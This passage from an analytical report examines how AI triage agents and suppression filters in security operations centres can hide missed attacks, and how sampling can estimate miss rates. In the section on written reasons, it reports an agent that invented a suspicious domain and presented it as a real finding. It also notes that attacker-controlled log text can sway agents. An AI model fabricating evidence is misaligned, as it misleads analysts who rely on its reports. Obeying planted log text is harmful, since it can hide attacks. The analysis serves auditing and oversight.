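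UnderDefense (2026), which sells its own agent, claims that in a trial on 500 real incidents the agent closed at least 95% of investigations as false positives by itself, and that people check the remaining 5%. Any attacks the agent wrongly closed would be in the 95%, so checking the other 5% can't reveal them.

Customers check the verdicts in different ways. In Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, a survey by another company that sells such agents, 57% of respondents said that a person reviews every verdict before the alert is closed. Another option, having senior analysts check a sample, was chosen by 40%, while 19% said they rely on the vendor's accuracy figures and 5% said they have no formal process. These figures total more than 100%, so respondents could evidently choose more than one answer.

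The usual measure of accuracy is agreement with people. Google Cloud compares its agent's verdicts with those of human experts on the same alerts and calls the result "verdict alignment". Among Prophet's respondents who use AI, 30% said its verdicts match an experienced analyst's at least 90% of the time. When attacks are rare, high overall agreement can hide missed attacks, just as an analyst's high overall accuracy can. Microsoft (2026) claims that its phishing agent identifies 6.5 times as many malicious alerts as analysts working alone, but this figure doesn't include malicious alerts that both missed.

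Microsoft also runs an agent that looks for attack activity that existing alerts missed, but it doesn't triage or close alerts. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) reports that customers graded 1,088 of the agent's alerts over 120 days and confirmed 80.1% of them. Customers can't grade alerts the agent never raised, so Freitas and Gharib tested for misses separately. They hid the alerts from one stage of the attack in each of ten complex incidents and checked whether the agent could recover that stage from the raw logs. With a newer model than the one customers had graded, the agent recovered about two-thirds of the hidden activity.

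*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of daily use. Two of the researchers worked as analysts in a university SOC for 14 months and built an agent that investigates a ticket and drafts a report. The agent can't close anything, so no alert is closed without a person. Six other analysts used it on 108 tickets between April and July 2026. They reused at least part of its text in 91% of tickets but kept its verdict in only 67%.

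Most of the disagreements arose because the agent was more cautious than the analysts. It called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of these as benign. Fifteen of those 26 concerned a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students at the university often use this service, but the agent had no source for that fact.

The 67% doesn't measure the agent's accuracy. Analysts chose which tickets to give it, and they read its draft before deciding, so their judgments weren't independent.

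The agent's three main users saved an estimated 30% to 50% of their time per ticket, though the estimate relies on the analysts' recollection of how long tickets took manually. A saving of that size would let the same team handle 1.4 to 2 times as many alerts, but the hypothetical SOC with ten shifts would need to handle about 21 times as many to review everything. Having a person approve every verdict keeps the agent's closures from becoming suppressed alerts, but it gives up most of the promised coverage. A SOC that wants an agent to investigate all 10,000 alerts has to let it close most of them without human review.

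### What a written reason adds to an audit

After a suppression rule closes an alert, an auditor has little to examine besides the alert and the rule. An agent can also record its search terms, the time range of each search, the results and an explanation linking the results to the verdict. The auditor can check each of these, which may be quicker than starting a new investigation. Software can search these records for, for example, every alert that the agent closed after all its searches returned no results.

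The agent's explanation is not evidence for its verdict, because the same model produces both and can write a plausible explanation for a wrong decision. In the university SOC, the agent once named as suspicious a web domain that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. The domain fitted the pattern described in the alert, and nothing in the draft distinguished it from a real finding. The analyst had to ask where the domain had come from to discover that the agent had invented it.

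Banstola and colleagues found that analysts hardly used the agent until its drafts included screenshots of the pages it had looked up. One analyst had insisted on repeating the searches by hand. A separate program captured the screenshots, and the model could not fake them because it could only produce text. In 90% of the later tickets, analysts kept at least some of the screenshots in their final reports.

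An agent can wrongly close an alert even when the records it cites are genuine and its explanation is accurate, because it may have searched in the wrong place. AIDA missed the only attack-related alert in its second scenario this way. The Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in a long scan, and the search returned only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge accepted this result as enough to close the alert.

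Text inside the logs can also influence an agent, because attackers may control some of what it reads.

So an auditor should confirm that the agent's explanation matches the records, but also ask which obvious searches are missing and whether the searches that came back empty could have found an attack. She can test an empty search by rerunning it for similar activity that she knows is in the log. It would also help to read the raw alert and write down a provisional verdict before opening the agent's explanation, since a persuasive explanation may sway her.

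## Why missed attacks among suppressed alerts stay unseen

By the end of the day, the analysts in the hypothetical SOC have labelled all 500 alerts in the queue, 9 of them as attack alerts. If the labels are right, their manager knows that the queue's precision is 1.8%. She can't calculate the filter's miss rate, because that also depends on how many of the 9,500 suppressed alerts came from attacks, and nobody has opened those. The worked example stipulates that there was one, but a real manager would have no such information. Her 500 labels fit all of these cases equally well:

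| Attack alerts among the 9,500 suppressed | Miss rate | Share of suppressed alerts that are harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 10% | 99.99% |
| 9 | 50% | 99.91% |
| 91 | 91% | 99.04% |

Labelling more of the alerts that analysts see doesn't help the manager estimate the miss rate. After a year, the analysts will have labelled 182,500 alerts, and the manager will know the precision to within about a tenth of a percentage point. But the miss rate could still be anything from zero, if no suppressed alert came from an attack, to 99.9%, if they all did. The top of that range is absurd, but the labels don't rule it out.

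### Verification bias and selective labels

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. They evaluate a new test by comparing its results with a reference standard, such as a biopsy, which shows more reliably who has the disease. But doctors mostly order biopsies after a positive test, so few patients with a negative result find out whether the test missed the disease.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, 75 of whom have a biopsy, and 50 turn out to have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 have cancer. Counting only the patients with biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. (Sensitivity is 100% minus the miss rate.)

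Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983, which applies the rates found in the biopsies to everyone with the same scan result:

- abnormal scans: 50 ÷ 75 × 100 ≈ 67 cancers
- normal scans: 5 ÷ 40 × 400 = 50 cancers

The corrected sensitivity is 67 ÷ 117, or 57%. The scan therefore misses more than four in ten cancers, compared with fewer than one in ten under the uncorrected figure.

The SOC is worse off than the hospital because its analysts check every alert that the filter passes and none that it suppresses. The second line of the calculation therefore becomes 0 ÷ 0 × 9,500, which is undefined. If the manager used only labelled alerts, the filter would have passed 9 of 9 known attack alerts, a sensitivity of 100%. She would get 100% for any filter that passed at least one attack alert.

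Her precision figure is sound, though. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) explain in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* that the chance of disease given a particular test result stays unbiased if that result alone determines who gets checked. Selective checking always biases sensitivity.

When checks of negative results find few missed cases, one case more or less can change the corrected sensitivity a lot. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cancers, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%. It would be 87% with one cancer and 100% with none. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported 100% sensitivity after correction. The study contained no false negatives, and a single one would have lowered the figure to 70%.

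Researchers often overlook verification bias. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 found that 26% had this bias and their authors hadn't recognised it.

A SOC can overlook missed attacks among its suppressed alerts if it assumes that any such attack would eventually cause visible trouble. De Groot and colleagues discuss a similar shortcut in a study of a test for ruling out elbow fractures. Patients with a positive result were due to have an X-ray, while those with a negative result got a phone call 7 to 10 days later, a check comparable to waiting for someone to report a breach. The original researchers treated the X-ray and the phone call as equivalent. But 181 patients with negative results had X-rays anyway, and a recalculation based on them put the test below the 97% reliability wanted for ruling out a fracture.

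In machine learning, the same difficulty is called selective labels. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues use the example of bail in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases him, so the known outcomes don't come from a random sample of defendants. In *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022), Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy study the harder version, in which past decision-makers also used information that nobody recorded, such as a defendant's manner.

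A SOC's filter doesn't rely on such hidden impressions, since all its inputs are recorded. But *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections often fail even when everything relevant was recorded. One common correction gives extra weight to labelled cases that resemble the unlabelled ones. If a filter suppresses every alert below a threshold, the analysts have no labelled alerts from below it to reweight. The SOC has to collect some, for example by examining a random sample of the suppressed alerts.

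### How a missed attack becomes a benign record

Suppose an attacker signs in with a stolen password and the filter closes the alert as benign. In Rapid7's SIEM, an analyst can create a similar record by clicking the quick "Close Alert" button, which automatically sets the verdict to "benign". Unless the record also notes who closed the alert and on what evidence, an engineer who reads it later can't tell whether anyone investigated the alert carefully before it was closed.

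Now suppose the engineer uses that day's records to compare the existing filter with a new one. The new filter passes the same 500 alerts and also the thief's login. According to the records the login was benign, so passing it counts as an error:

| | Correct decisions according to the records | Correct decisions in fact |
|---|---|---|
| Old filter | 9,509 | 9,508 |
| New filter | 9,508 | 9,509 |

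The new filter catches all ten attack alerts and comes second.

Leaving unopened alerts out of the test would remove the false penalty but wouldn't reveal the improvement. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting this problem at a small-loans company. If the software recommended refusing a loan that a loan officer had approved, he could look up whether the borrower had repaid. He couldn't check the software's recommendation to approve a loan that the officer had refused, because that loan was never made. Similarly, the SOC can find out which attacks in the old queue a new filter would miss, but not which attacks among the suppressed alerts it would catch.

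If the engineer retrains the filter on these records, it learns to classify sign-ins like the thief's as harmless. The next one gets a lower score, the software closes it, and the records gain another example labelled benign. Training only on alerts that analysts have labelled, as with AACT, avoids this error. The filter then has no example of that attack, which is less harmful but still leaves it unprepared to detect one.

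The last step is to report agreement with the records, or with the analysts who made them, as accuracy. According to Rapid7's documentation, its triage service "emulates the behavior of a human analyst". In 2024 the company described a continuous feedback loop in which its analysts check the models' output and its data scientists adjust the models. Such a loop can correct any mistake that an analyst notices, but if the analysts and the model both judge an attack harmless, the mistake remains and counts as agreement.

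Tuning by hand can go wrong in the same way. A detection rule whose alerts have all been closed as benign looks like a good candidate for removal, whether or not anyone investigated them. In Prophet Security's survey, 40% of respondents said they had switched off a detection rule, or might do so, because they lacked the resources to investigate its alerts. Once a rule is off, an attack it would have detected may raise no alert at all, which leaves the SOC with no suppressed alert to check.

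### What 99.93% accuracy can mean

A filter that misses every attack can have higher accuracy than one that catches most of them. In the worked example, a filter that suppressed all 10,000 alerts would be right about 9,990 of them, an accuracy of 99.9%. The filter that catches nine of the ten attack alerts is right about only 9,508, or 95.1%, because it also passes 491 harmless alerts to the queue.

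Rapid7, which sells security software and monitors customers' networks, advertises a figure of 99.93% for its AI triage. The wording varies:

- Rapid7's *Helping us help you* (2025) puts it as triage that "operates with 99.93% accuracy".
- The headline of a product announcement by Wraight, *InsightIDR AI Alert Triage Automatically Classifies Alerts with 99.93% Accuracy*, makes the same claim.
- A later version of that announcement, Rapid7's *InsightIDR AI Alert Triage Automatically Classifies Alerts with 99.93% Benign Alert Accuracy* (2025), adds two words to the headline and also calls the figure a "benign alert closure rate".
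- A Rapid7 press release describes AI that "closes benign alerts with 99.93% accuracy".

These phrases allow at least three readings, which have very different consequences for the hypothetical SOC:

| If 99.93% is the share of... | Then in the worked example... |
|---|---|
| all alerts that the software classifies correctly | it makes 7 errors in 10,000 alerts, and all 7 could be missed attack alerts |
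| suppressed alerts that are harmless | about 7 of the 9,500 suppressed alerts come from attacks, a miss rate of about 70% |
| harmless alerts that the software closes | it leaves 7 of the 9,990 harmless alerts open, and it could pass all 10 attack alerts or none |

The second reading is perhaps the most natural one for "closes benign alerts with 99.93% accuracy". On that reading, the figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if the SOC suppressed 9,500 alerts at random, 99.9% of them would be harmless.

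None of this shows that Rapid7's filter is bad. If 1% of its alerts came from attacks and it suppressed 95% of all alerts, the second reading would imply a miss rate of about 7%. But a customer would need the base rate and the suppression rate to calculate the miss rate, and Rapid7 gives neither alongside its figure. It also doesn't give a miss rate or explain how it established which closed alerts were really benign.

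It's also unclear which alerts the 99.93% covers. Rapid7's announcement, as updated on 29 April 2025, gives the volume as 4.8 trillion alerts a week. The 2 May version gives it as more than 8 trillion, with the same 99.93%. If the percentage applied to all 8 trillion, the remaining 0.07% would be 5.6 billion alerts a week. And if the software spared analysts 8 trillion alerts, the 200 hours a week that Rapid7 says the software saves would come to less than a millionth of a second per alert. The trillions presumably count raw log events, and the 99.93% must come from a much smaller set.

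### Intezer's 25 million alerts

To learn what a filter hides, someone has to investigate the alerts it would normally suppress. The triage vendor Intezer used its software to investigate more than 25 million customer alerts of every severity, including the low-severity and informational ones that many SOCs skip. Schonberg (2026) writes in *Alert fatigue is costing you*, a summary for Intezer, that nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began as low-severity or informational alerts. The share was nearly 2% for endpoints (laptops, servers and other individual machines).

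A SOC that ignored every low-severity and informational alert would have missed about 1% of the incidents that Intezer confirmed. This miss rate, counted in incidents, would meet the 2% limit that Ndichu and colleagues describe as typical. The severity cut-off would therefore have performed rather well, although Schonberg presents the result as evidence against severity grades.

The absolute number of missed threats sounds more worrying. Schonberg estimates that a typical organisation with 450,000 alerts a year leaves about 50 real threats uninvestigated, and The Hacker News puts the number at 54. But The Hacker News describes its figure as 1% of the 450,000 alerts, which would be 4,500.

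The figure of 54 makes sense only as 1% of incidents, which would mean the organisation has about 5,400 confirmed incidents a year, or 1.2% of its alerts. This is inferred, but it is consistent with Intezer's statement that its software escalates fewer than 2% of alerts.

Most of Intezer's "incidents" are probably failed attempts, such as phishing emails that nobody fell for. A typical organisation would have 5,400 incidents a year, or about 15 a day, whereas Yang and colleagues counted 11 true attacks at a large supercomputing centre in four years. The Hacker News calls the 54 "real compromises", but the numbers don't support that description.

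Schonberg makes a similar slip on endpoints. He first writes that nearly 2% of incidents came from low-severity alerts, which is a miss rate, and later that 1.9% of low-severity alerts were incidents, which is an elusion rate. For an organisation with 100,000 low-severity endpoint alerts a year, a 1.9% elusion rate would mean 1,900 overlooked incidents, which is hard to reconcile with a total of about 50. The news site Enterprise Security Tech uses the first version in *Enterprises Are Still Training Themselves to Miss Real Cyberattacks* and describes the 1% as a share of verified incidents.

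The larger problem is that Intezer's own product determined what counted as an incident. The Hacker News reports "98% verdict accuracy" for it. If that means 2% of all verdicts were wrong, about 500,000 of the 25 million were errors. At the ratio estimated above, the whole data set would contain about 300,000 incidents, of which roughly 3,000 began as low-severity alerts. Errors in a small fraction of the verdicts could therefore create or erase the finding. Any attack the software misclassified as harmless is missing from the count, and people saw fewer than 2% of the alerts.

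A wrong verdict can also have lasting effects, because Intezer uses its product's verdicts to tune customers' detection rules (Help Net Security, *Intezer AI SOC removes MDR limits with autonomous triage and optimization*). Schonberg rightly criticises other SOCs for never learning from alerts they don't investigate. Intezer does use such alerts for tuning, but much of the feedback from them consists of its product's own verdicts.

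The memory scans are better evidence. For 82,000 alerts, Intezer examined the working memory of the machine involved, where malicious software can run without leaving a file on the disk. It found 2,600 active infections, and in 51% of them the endpoint security product had already marked the threat as "mitigated", meaning dealt with. That is about 1,300 machines, or 1.6% of the scans, which matches the share Schonberg gives.

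Here a different kind of check contradicted the original verdict, and a SOC that trusted the "mitigated" label would have closed all 1,300 alerts. The finding supports checking such labels, but it doesn't show how often they are wrong, because that depends on how many of the 82,000 machines had the label. The label was wrong about 3% of the time if half of the machines had it, and more than a quarter of the time if only 5,000 did.

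The scans covered about 0.3% of the 25 million alerts, and neither Schonberg nor The Hacker News explains how Intezer chose what to scan. If it scanned machines that already looked suspicious, the 3.2% infection rate would overstate the rate among the rest, another case of verification bias. Some of the "infections" may also have been authorised tests. The malware found includes Cobalt Strike and Mimikatz, which are used by criminals but also by testers whom companies hire to attack their own networks.

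### Sixty percent of respondents remember a missed alert

Prophet Security asked its 250 survey respondents whether an alert they had ignored or never investigated had later "proved material". Sixty percent said yes, and 34% said it had happened at least three times in twelve months. Prophet defines "material" as having "risked" the exposure of customer data, downtime or disruption to the business. Some of the coverage left out "risked". Davison (2026), in *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored*, writes that the alerts became incidents "exposing customer data, disrupting operations, or creating measurable business risk", and Expert Insights also reports that they exposed data.

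Even in its weaker form, the answer suggests that suppressed alerts sometimes matter and that some teams find out. The 60% is not a miss rate, because it is a share of respondents, and an organisation that overlooked one important alert in a year gives the same answer as one that overlooked a hundred.

In the survey, the median organisation receives about 100 alerts a day, and the median share left uninvestigated is 22%, which would make about 8,000 uninvestigated alerts a year. If three of these proved material, the rate would be about one in 2,700. The true rate could be much higher, because this counts only the material alerts that were discovered.

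For the same reason, the other 40% may not have a better record. A respondent can honestly answer "no" because the team missed nothing or because it never discovered what it missed. Among organisations with more than 5,000 employees, 46% reported three or more cases, compared with 13% of the smallest. Larger organisations have more alerts to miss, but they may also have more people to trace breaches back to old alerts.

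Prophet's figures on threat hunting suggest that searching for missed attacks makes a team more likely to find them. Of the teams that hunt at least weekly, 49% had found malicious activity that their detection tools missed, compared with 8% of those that never hunt. The 8% is odd, since a team that never hunts shouldn't have found anything by hunting. Perhaps someone else hunted on its behalf, or some respondents interpreted the question loosely.

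### Whether anyone oversees the filter

Companies that sell automatic triage often promise human oversight as well. Rapid7 lists "human oversight of automatic classification" among its product's features, and says it documents every alert and leaves an "opportunity for human intervention". Customers can also see which inputs led the model to close an alert. This helps someone who has already decided to check a particular alert, but the opportunity to intervene doesn't mean that anyone examines the alert. Rapid7 also advertises a case in which its models dealt with more than 8,000 alerts "without human intervention".

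Stellar Cyber's *Alert Auto Triage* documentation describes "automation with human oversight". The software classifies alerts before a person reviews them and directs the person's attention to the "high-confidence and high-impact" incidents. This is a sensible way to save time, but it also steers people away from the alerts where the software might have missed an attack.

A person who approves the software's responses to the alerts that the filter passes can stop it from, for example, locking the account of a clerk who is on holiday. But she doesn't oversee the filter itself, because she never sees the attacks it suppresses. The only filtering mistakes she sees are harmless alerts that reached the queue. If she reports these and an engineer adjusts the filter accordingly, each adjustment makes it suppress more alerts.

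Expel describes a different arrangement, in which its triage agent recommends a verdict and sets the alert's priority but never closes an alert, and an analyst makes every final decision. Analysts who open every alert the agent marks as harmless are overseeing its verdicts, but approving closures in bulk without reading the alerts has the same effect as suppressing them.

One reply is that people oversee the filter in advance, because they write its rules, approve them and can change them at any time. This is a strong reply for simple suppression rules. Someone is accountable for the rule, and a colleague who reads the allowlist entry for the vulnerability scanner can see that it is too broad and ask for a narrower one. She needs no labels to do this, and she may prevent a miss that no later check would find.

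The reviewer of a suppression rule approves a description of the alerts it will match, but can't tell from that description whether a future match will come from an attacker. Testing the rule on past alerts helps only if someone investigated them properly, and the alerts most likely to match may be ones that analysts have been closing by habit. The rule can also become unsafe after the review as conditions change.

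The reply is even weaker for learned filters. Nobody can read a model made of hundreds of decision trees and foresee that it will close the alert for the clerk's 03:10 login. Reviewers can inspect the training data, the threshold and individual decisions, but to approve the model as a whole they must rely mostly on summary measures of its performance. If the main measure is accuracy against old closures, the reviewers will overlook the same kinds of attack as the filter.

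## What a random sample of suppressed alerts can show

The manager in the worked example can't calculate her filter's miss rate, because nobody has opened the 9,500 alerts it suppressed. She could ask analysts to open a sample of them. If every suppressed alert has the same chance of being selected, she can use the sample to draw conclusions about the rest.

The analysts will probably find no attack. But a clean sample still tells her something, because it would be unlikely if the filter were hiding a great many attacks. Let *e* be the elusion rate, the share of suppressed alerts that are attack alerts. The chance that *n* randomly chosen alerts are all harmless is then (1 − *e*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

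(1 − *e*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *e*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*e* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *e*) is almost exactly −*e* when *e* is small. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this formula to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. After 300 operations without a particular complication, a surgeon can't rule out a 1% risk of it.

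The manager also cannot rule out a 1% elusion rate after 300 clean reviews, which would mean 95 missed attack alerts a day among the 9,500 suppressed. The table shows what the manager could conclude from larger clean samples. Its miss rates are based on the worked example, in which the filter passes nine attack alerts a day.

| Clean reviews | Upper limit on elusion rate | Missed attack alerts a day | Miss rate | Analyst shifts |
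|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 95 | 91% | 6 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5 | 51% | 63 |
| 28,500 | 0.01% | 1 | 10% | 594 |

The work in the last row would occupy nearly three full-time analysts for a year. To show that the miss rate was below 2%, or one missed attack alert every five days, the SOC would need 142,500 clean reviews, which would take almost 3,000 shifts.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the sample contains no attack alerts. The example filter misses one attack alert a day, so 28,500 reviewed alerts would include three on average, and none only 5% of the time. Finding three raises the upper limit from 3 ÷ *n* to about 7.8 ÷ *n*, or 2.6 missed attack alerts a day. After 594 shifts, the manager of a filter with a 10% miss rate could say only that the rate was probably below 22%.

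She should also spread the reviews over the year, at about 78 a day. Opening every suppressed alert for three days would take the same effort and give an exact count for those days. But it would show almost nothing about the other 362 days, when attackers might be busier or a new rule might be hiding more.

### The chance of catching one missed attack

A random sample can measure the filter's miss rate fairly well and still leave nearly all the missed attacks undiscovered. If one of today's 9,500 suppressed alerts comes from an attack, the probability that a random sample of *n* alerts includes it is *n* ÷ 9,500. That is 0.8% for 78 reviews and 3.2% for 300. A 50% chance would require 4,750 reviews a day, which would take 99 shifts.

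If the SOC reviewed 300 suppressed alerts a day for a year, the work would take more than six shifts a day, on top of the ten for the queue. The 109,500 reviews would uncover 11 or 12 of the year's 365 missed attack alerts, enough for a rough estimate of the miss rate. Analysts could also use each one to search for others that involve the same account, address or suppression rule. But the daily sample would find too few missed alerts to be a dependable way to stop attacks.

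A random sample is much more likely to include an alert from a noisy intrusion, one that raises many alerts. If an intruder causes 100 suppressed alerts in one day, a sample of 300 has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. With 10 alerts, the chance falls to 27%. The database intrusion at the supercomputing centre raised 1,101 alerts, so even a small sample would probably have included one if a filter had suppressed them all.

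### Acceptance sampling

Factories have long decided whether to accept a batch of goods by checking a small random sample of items and rejecting the batch if too many of them are defective. According to *Choosing a Sampling Plan*, a guide from the American standards institute NIST, the US military developed tables for this during the Second World War. The International Organization for Standardization adopted them in 1974 as ISO 2859.

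The tables depend on an acceptance quality limit (AQL), a percentage of defective items. The Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) defines it as the limit of a satisfactory average over a continuing series of batches. The user chooses an AQL and an inspection level, looks up the batch size and reads off how many items to inspect and how many of them may be defective.

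The method can cover records and administrative procedures as well as manufactured goods, according to *ISO 2859-1:2026*, a summary from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). *How to measure SOC quality* (Peters and Hencinski, 2021) explains how Expel, a monitoring company, uses it to check its analysts' work. Peters and Hencinski say their example uses made-up numbers for a real process. About 500 alerts reach analysts each day, and software picks 20 at random from the day and night shifts. An inspector reviews each one using a check sheet of specific questions about whether the analyst followed the right process, and corrects and records any defects. The day's work passes if there are no more than four defects.

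That limit of four appears to come from a misreading of the standard. Peters and Hencinski call it an "AQL limit" of four defects, but an AQL of 4 means 4%. QCADVISOR's *Single Sampling Plan for Normal Inspection (ISO 2859-1)* (2023), a copy of the tables, gives a sample of 20 for a batch of 281 to 500 items at Expel's inspection level. At an AQL of 4%, the batch passes only if the sample contains no more than two defective items. No plan in the table combines a sample of 20 with a limit of four.

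The difference matters if the work is poor. These are the chances that a day passes, counting each alert as either sound or faulty:

| True share of faulty alerts | Up to 4 permitted | Up to 2 permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 99.9% | 96% |
| 10% | 96% | 68% |
| 20% | 63% | 21% |
| 30% | 24% | 4% |

If analysts handled one alert in ten badly, the SOC would fail on about one day in 23 under Expel's limit and almost one day in three under the standard's limit.

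The same limit of four looks stranger for the company's smaller batches. Peters and Hencinski sample five of about 30 daily investigations, so a day would fail only if all five were faulty. They also sample up to three incidents, and even if all three were badly handled, the day would pass unless the inspector counted several defects in one incident, which the check sheet may allow.

Expel's scheme is still useful, partly because it doesn't depend only on the daily verdict. A month of daily checks covers 600 alerts, enough to estimate a 10% fault rate to within about 2.4 percentage points. Peters and Hencinski also track defects by type of work. For example, after inspectors found that analysts were investigating alerts from Amazon's cloud service inconsistently, the company automated part of that work.

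But the scheme tests only how well analysts handled the alerts that reached them. All 500 alerts came from that group, so the scheme can't show what a filter suppressed.

Inspecting the suppressed alerts instead wouldn't solve the problem. For a batch of 9,500 at the same inspection level, the table gives a sample of 80. Even if the filter had suppressed all ten of the day's attack alerts, there would be a 92% chance that the sample contained none of them. The strictest plan in the table, for an AQL of 0.01%, requires a sample of 1,250 and allows no defects. Checking that many alerts would take 26 shifts, and a filter that had suppressed all ten attack alerts would still pass about a quarter of the time.

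The standard's designers didn't intend it for faults this rare and serious. The 1989 edition warns that its plans are unsuitable where defects number a few per million. The Department of Defense's earlier *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1963) lets the buyer require inspection of every item for "critical" defects, such as those likely to endanger users. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the current international edition, also has a separate clause on critical faults. A suppressed attack alert resembles a critical defect more than a cosmetic one, but a SOC can't inspect every suppressed alert.

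Expel's *How does SOC quality management balance speed and accuracy?* (2026) still recommends AQL sampling, but also describes software that uses AI to check all of the analysts' work. Checking everything removes sampling uncertainty, but the AI can still make mistakes. The software covers only alerts that analysts worked on, so it misses any that were suppressed before an analyst saw them.

Intezer, which sells automated triage, samples from a more useful pool. Its chief executive writes in *Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC* (Tevet, 2025) that analysts check a random 5% of all the alerts its software processes, including those it closes. He gives a margin of error of less than 2% at 95% confidence. That may be precise enough for estimating overall accuracy, but an error of 2% across the 9,500 suppressed alerts in the worked example would be 190 alerts.

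The size of the sample is more promising than the stated margin. A vendor with many customers can review far more alerts than one SOC can, and 50,000 reviews of closed alerts that found no attacks would put an upper limit of 0.006% on the elusion rate. That rate would be an average over all customers, though, so a bad suppression rule at one of them would hardly affect it. Tevet doesn't report how many attacks the samples have found among closed alerts, which is the number a customer would need.

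### Elusion tests in legal document review

Lawyers face a similar problem when a court orders a company to hand over every relevant email. The company uses search terms or a classifier to select some of its millions of emails. An elusion test then checks a random sample of the rest, known as the null set, for relevant emails that were missed.

In *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, a patent dispute over a fan worn around the neck, the two sides disagreed about whether Deal Genius had produced all its relevant emails. Sidley, a law firm, explains that the null set there included emails that matched no search term and those that reviewers had read and judged irrelevant. As FindLaw records, an order of January 2023 required Deal Genius to:

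1. produce the relevant emails that its searches had found;
2. review a sample of the null set;
3. hand over any relevant emails in the sample within ten days of the first production;
4. disclose the size of the null set, the size of the sample and the number of relevant emails it contained.

The last step would be worth including in contracts for automated triage. With the same three numbers, a SOC's customer could calculate the upper limit on the elusion rate instead of having to interpret a phrase such as "99.93% accuracy".

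The sample is often small. *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation (Part I)*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, describes a habit of using 95% confidence and a margin of error of 2% to 5%. At 5%, the usual formula gives a sample of about 384 documents for any large collection. The article criticises choosing these settings without considering the data.

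A sample of 384 can nevertheless be adequate in a lawsuit because relevant documents are often common. Suppose a company has found 20,000 relevant emails and set aside 100,000 others. If a random sample of 384 from the 100,000 contains nothing relevant, then probably no more than about 0.8% of the 100,000, or 780 emails, are relevant. The company has then found at least 96% of the relevant emails. In the hypothetical SOC, where the filter passes nine attack alerts a day, the same sample result would be consistent with the filter missing as many as 74 others a day, a miss rate of 89%.

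It would make more sense to start with the largest acceptable miss rate and work out the sample from that. ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation (Part II)* takes this approach for documents, using the number of relevant documents found, the size of the null set, the target recall (100% minus the miss rate) and the expected elusion rate. For a SOC, the calculation is:

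largest acceptable elusion rate = attack alerts passed × miss rate ÷ (1 − miss rate) ÷ suppressed alerts

If nine attack alerts were passed and the maximum miss rate is 50%, at most 9 in 9,500 suppressed alerts can be attacks. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the number of clean reviews needed to support the limit, about 3,170. A maximum miss rate of 10% requires the 28,500 calculated earlier.

Courts don't require these tests to be perfect. Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* discusses a case in which the court found an elusion test to be a reasonable and proportional check on search terms that the parties had agreed on. If the sample turned up relevant documents, the other side could ask for a further search. An opponent in a lawsuit has a reason to ask, whereas usually nobody outside a SOC knows that there are suppressed alerts to check.

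ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can make a search look more complete than it was. It recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have already read, both those they judged relevant and those they didn't. In the hypothetical SOC, the equivalent of a relevant document that a reviewer rejected is an attack alert that the filter passed to the queue and an analyst closed as harmless. Neither the nine known attack alerts nor the 9,500 suppressed ones would include it. Checks like Expel's could find it, so they complement an audit of the filter.

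### Below-the-line tests in banks

Much of the software banks use to look for money laundering relies on fixed thresholds. Suppose a rule raises an alert when a customer deposits more than $10,000 in cash in a week. Investigators waste time on ordinary shopkeepers if the threshold is too low, but launderers can keep their deposits below it if it is too high.

A below-the-line test checks for suspicious activity just under the threshold. Deloitte's *Optimizing rule-based transaction monitoring systems* describes it as one of two tests that banks use to decide whether to change a threshold. Protiviti's *Tuning Suspicious Transaction Monitoring Scenarios* describes a procedure in which staff adjust the threshold in a test copy of the system and run the rule again. For the cash rule, they might lower it to $9,000. Investigators then review the alerts and compare them with known warning signs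 and with the suspicious activity reports the bank has filed. If many customers between $9,000 and $10,000 look suspicious, the bank has reason to lower the real threshold.

There may be too many new alerts to review them all, so banks take a sample. *Threshold tuning of transaction monitoring models* explains that the sample is used to check that the risk of misclassifying transactions stays within what the bank will accept. One published example, for a system handling about 140,000 wire transfers a day, uses a sample of 384, based on the same 95% confidence level and 5% margin of error as in legal review.

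The closest equivalent in the hypothetical SOC would be to sample the alerts that the filter ranked from 501st to 750th. This could show that the cut-off was too strict. But it would miss an attack alert that the filter had ranked 6,000th because it looked like a holiday login, or one that an allowlist had removed before the ranking. An elusion test samples from all of these groups, but most of the alerts it selects for review are ones that nobody has any particular reason to think were wrongly suppressed.

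### When the reviewer is wrong

The calculations so far assume that analysts correctly judge each suppressed alert they open. When attacks are this rare, if analysts mistake even a small fraction of harmless alerts for attacks, those mistakes can outnumber the real attacks they find.

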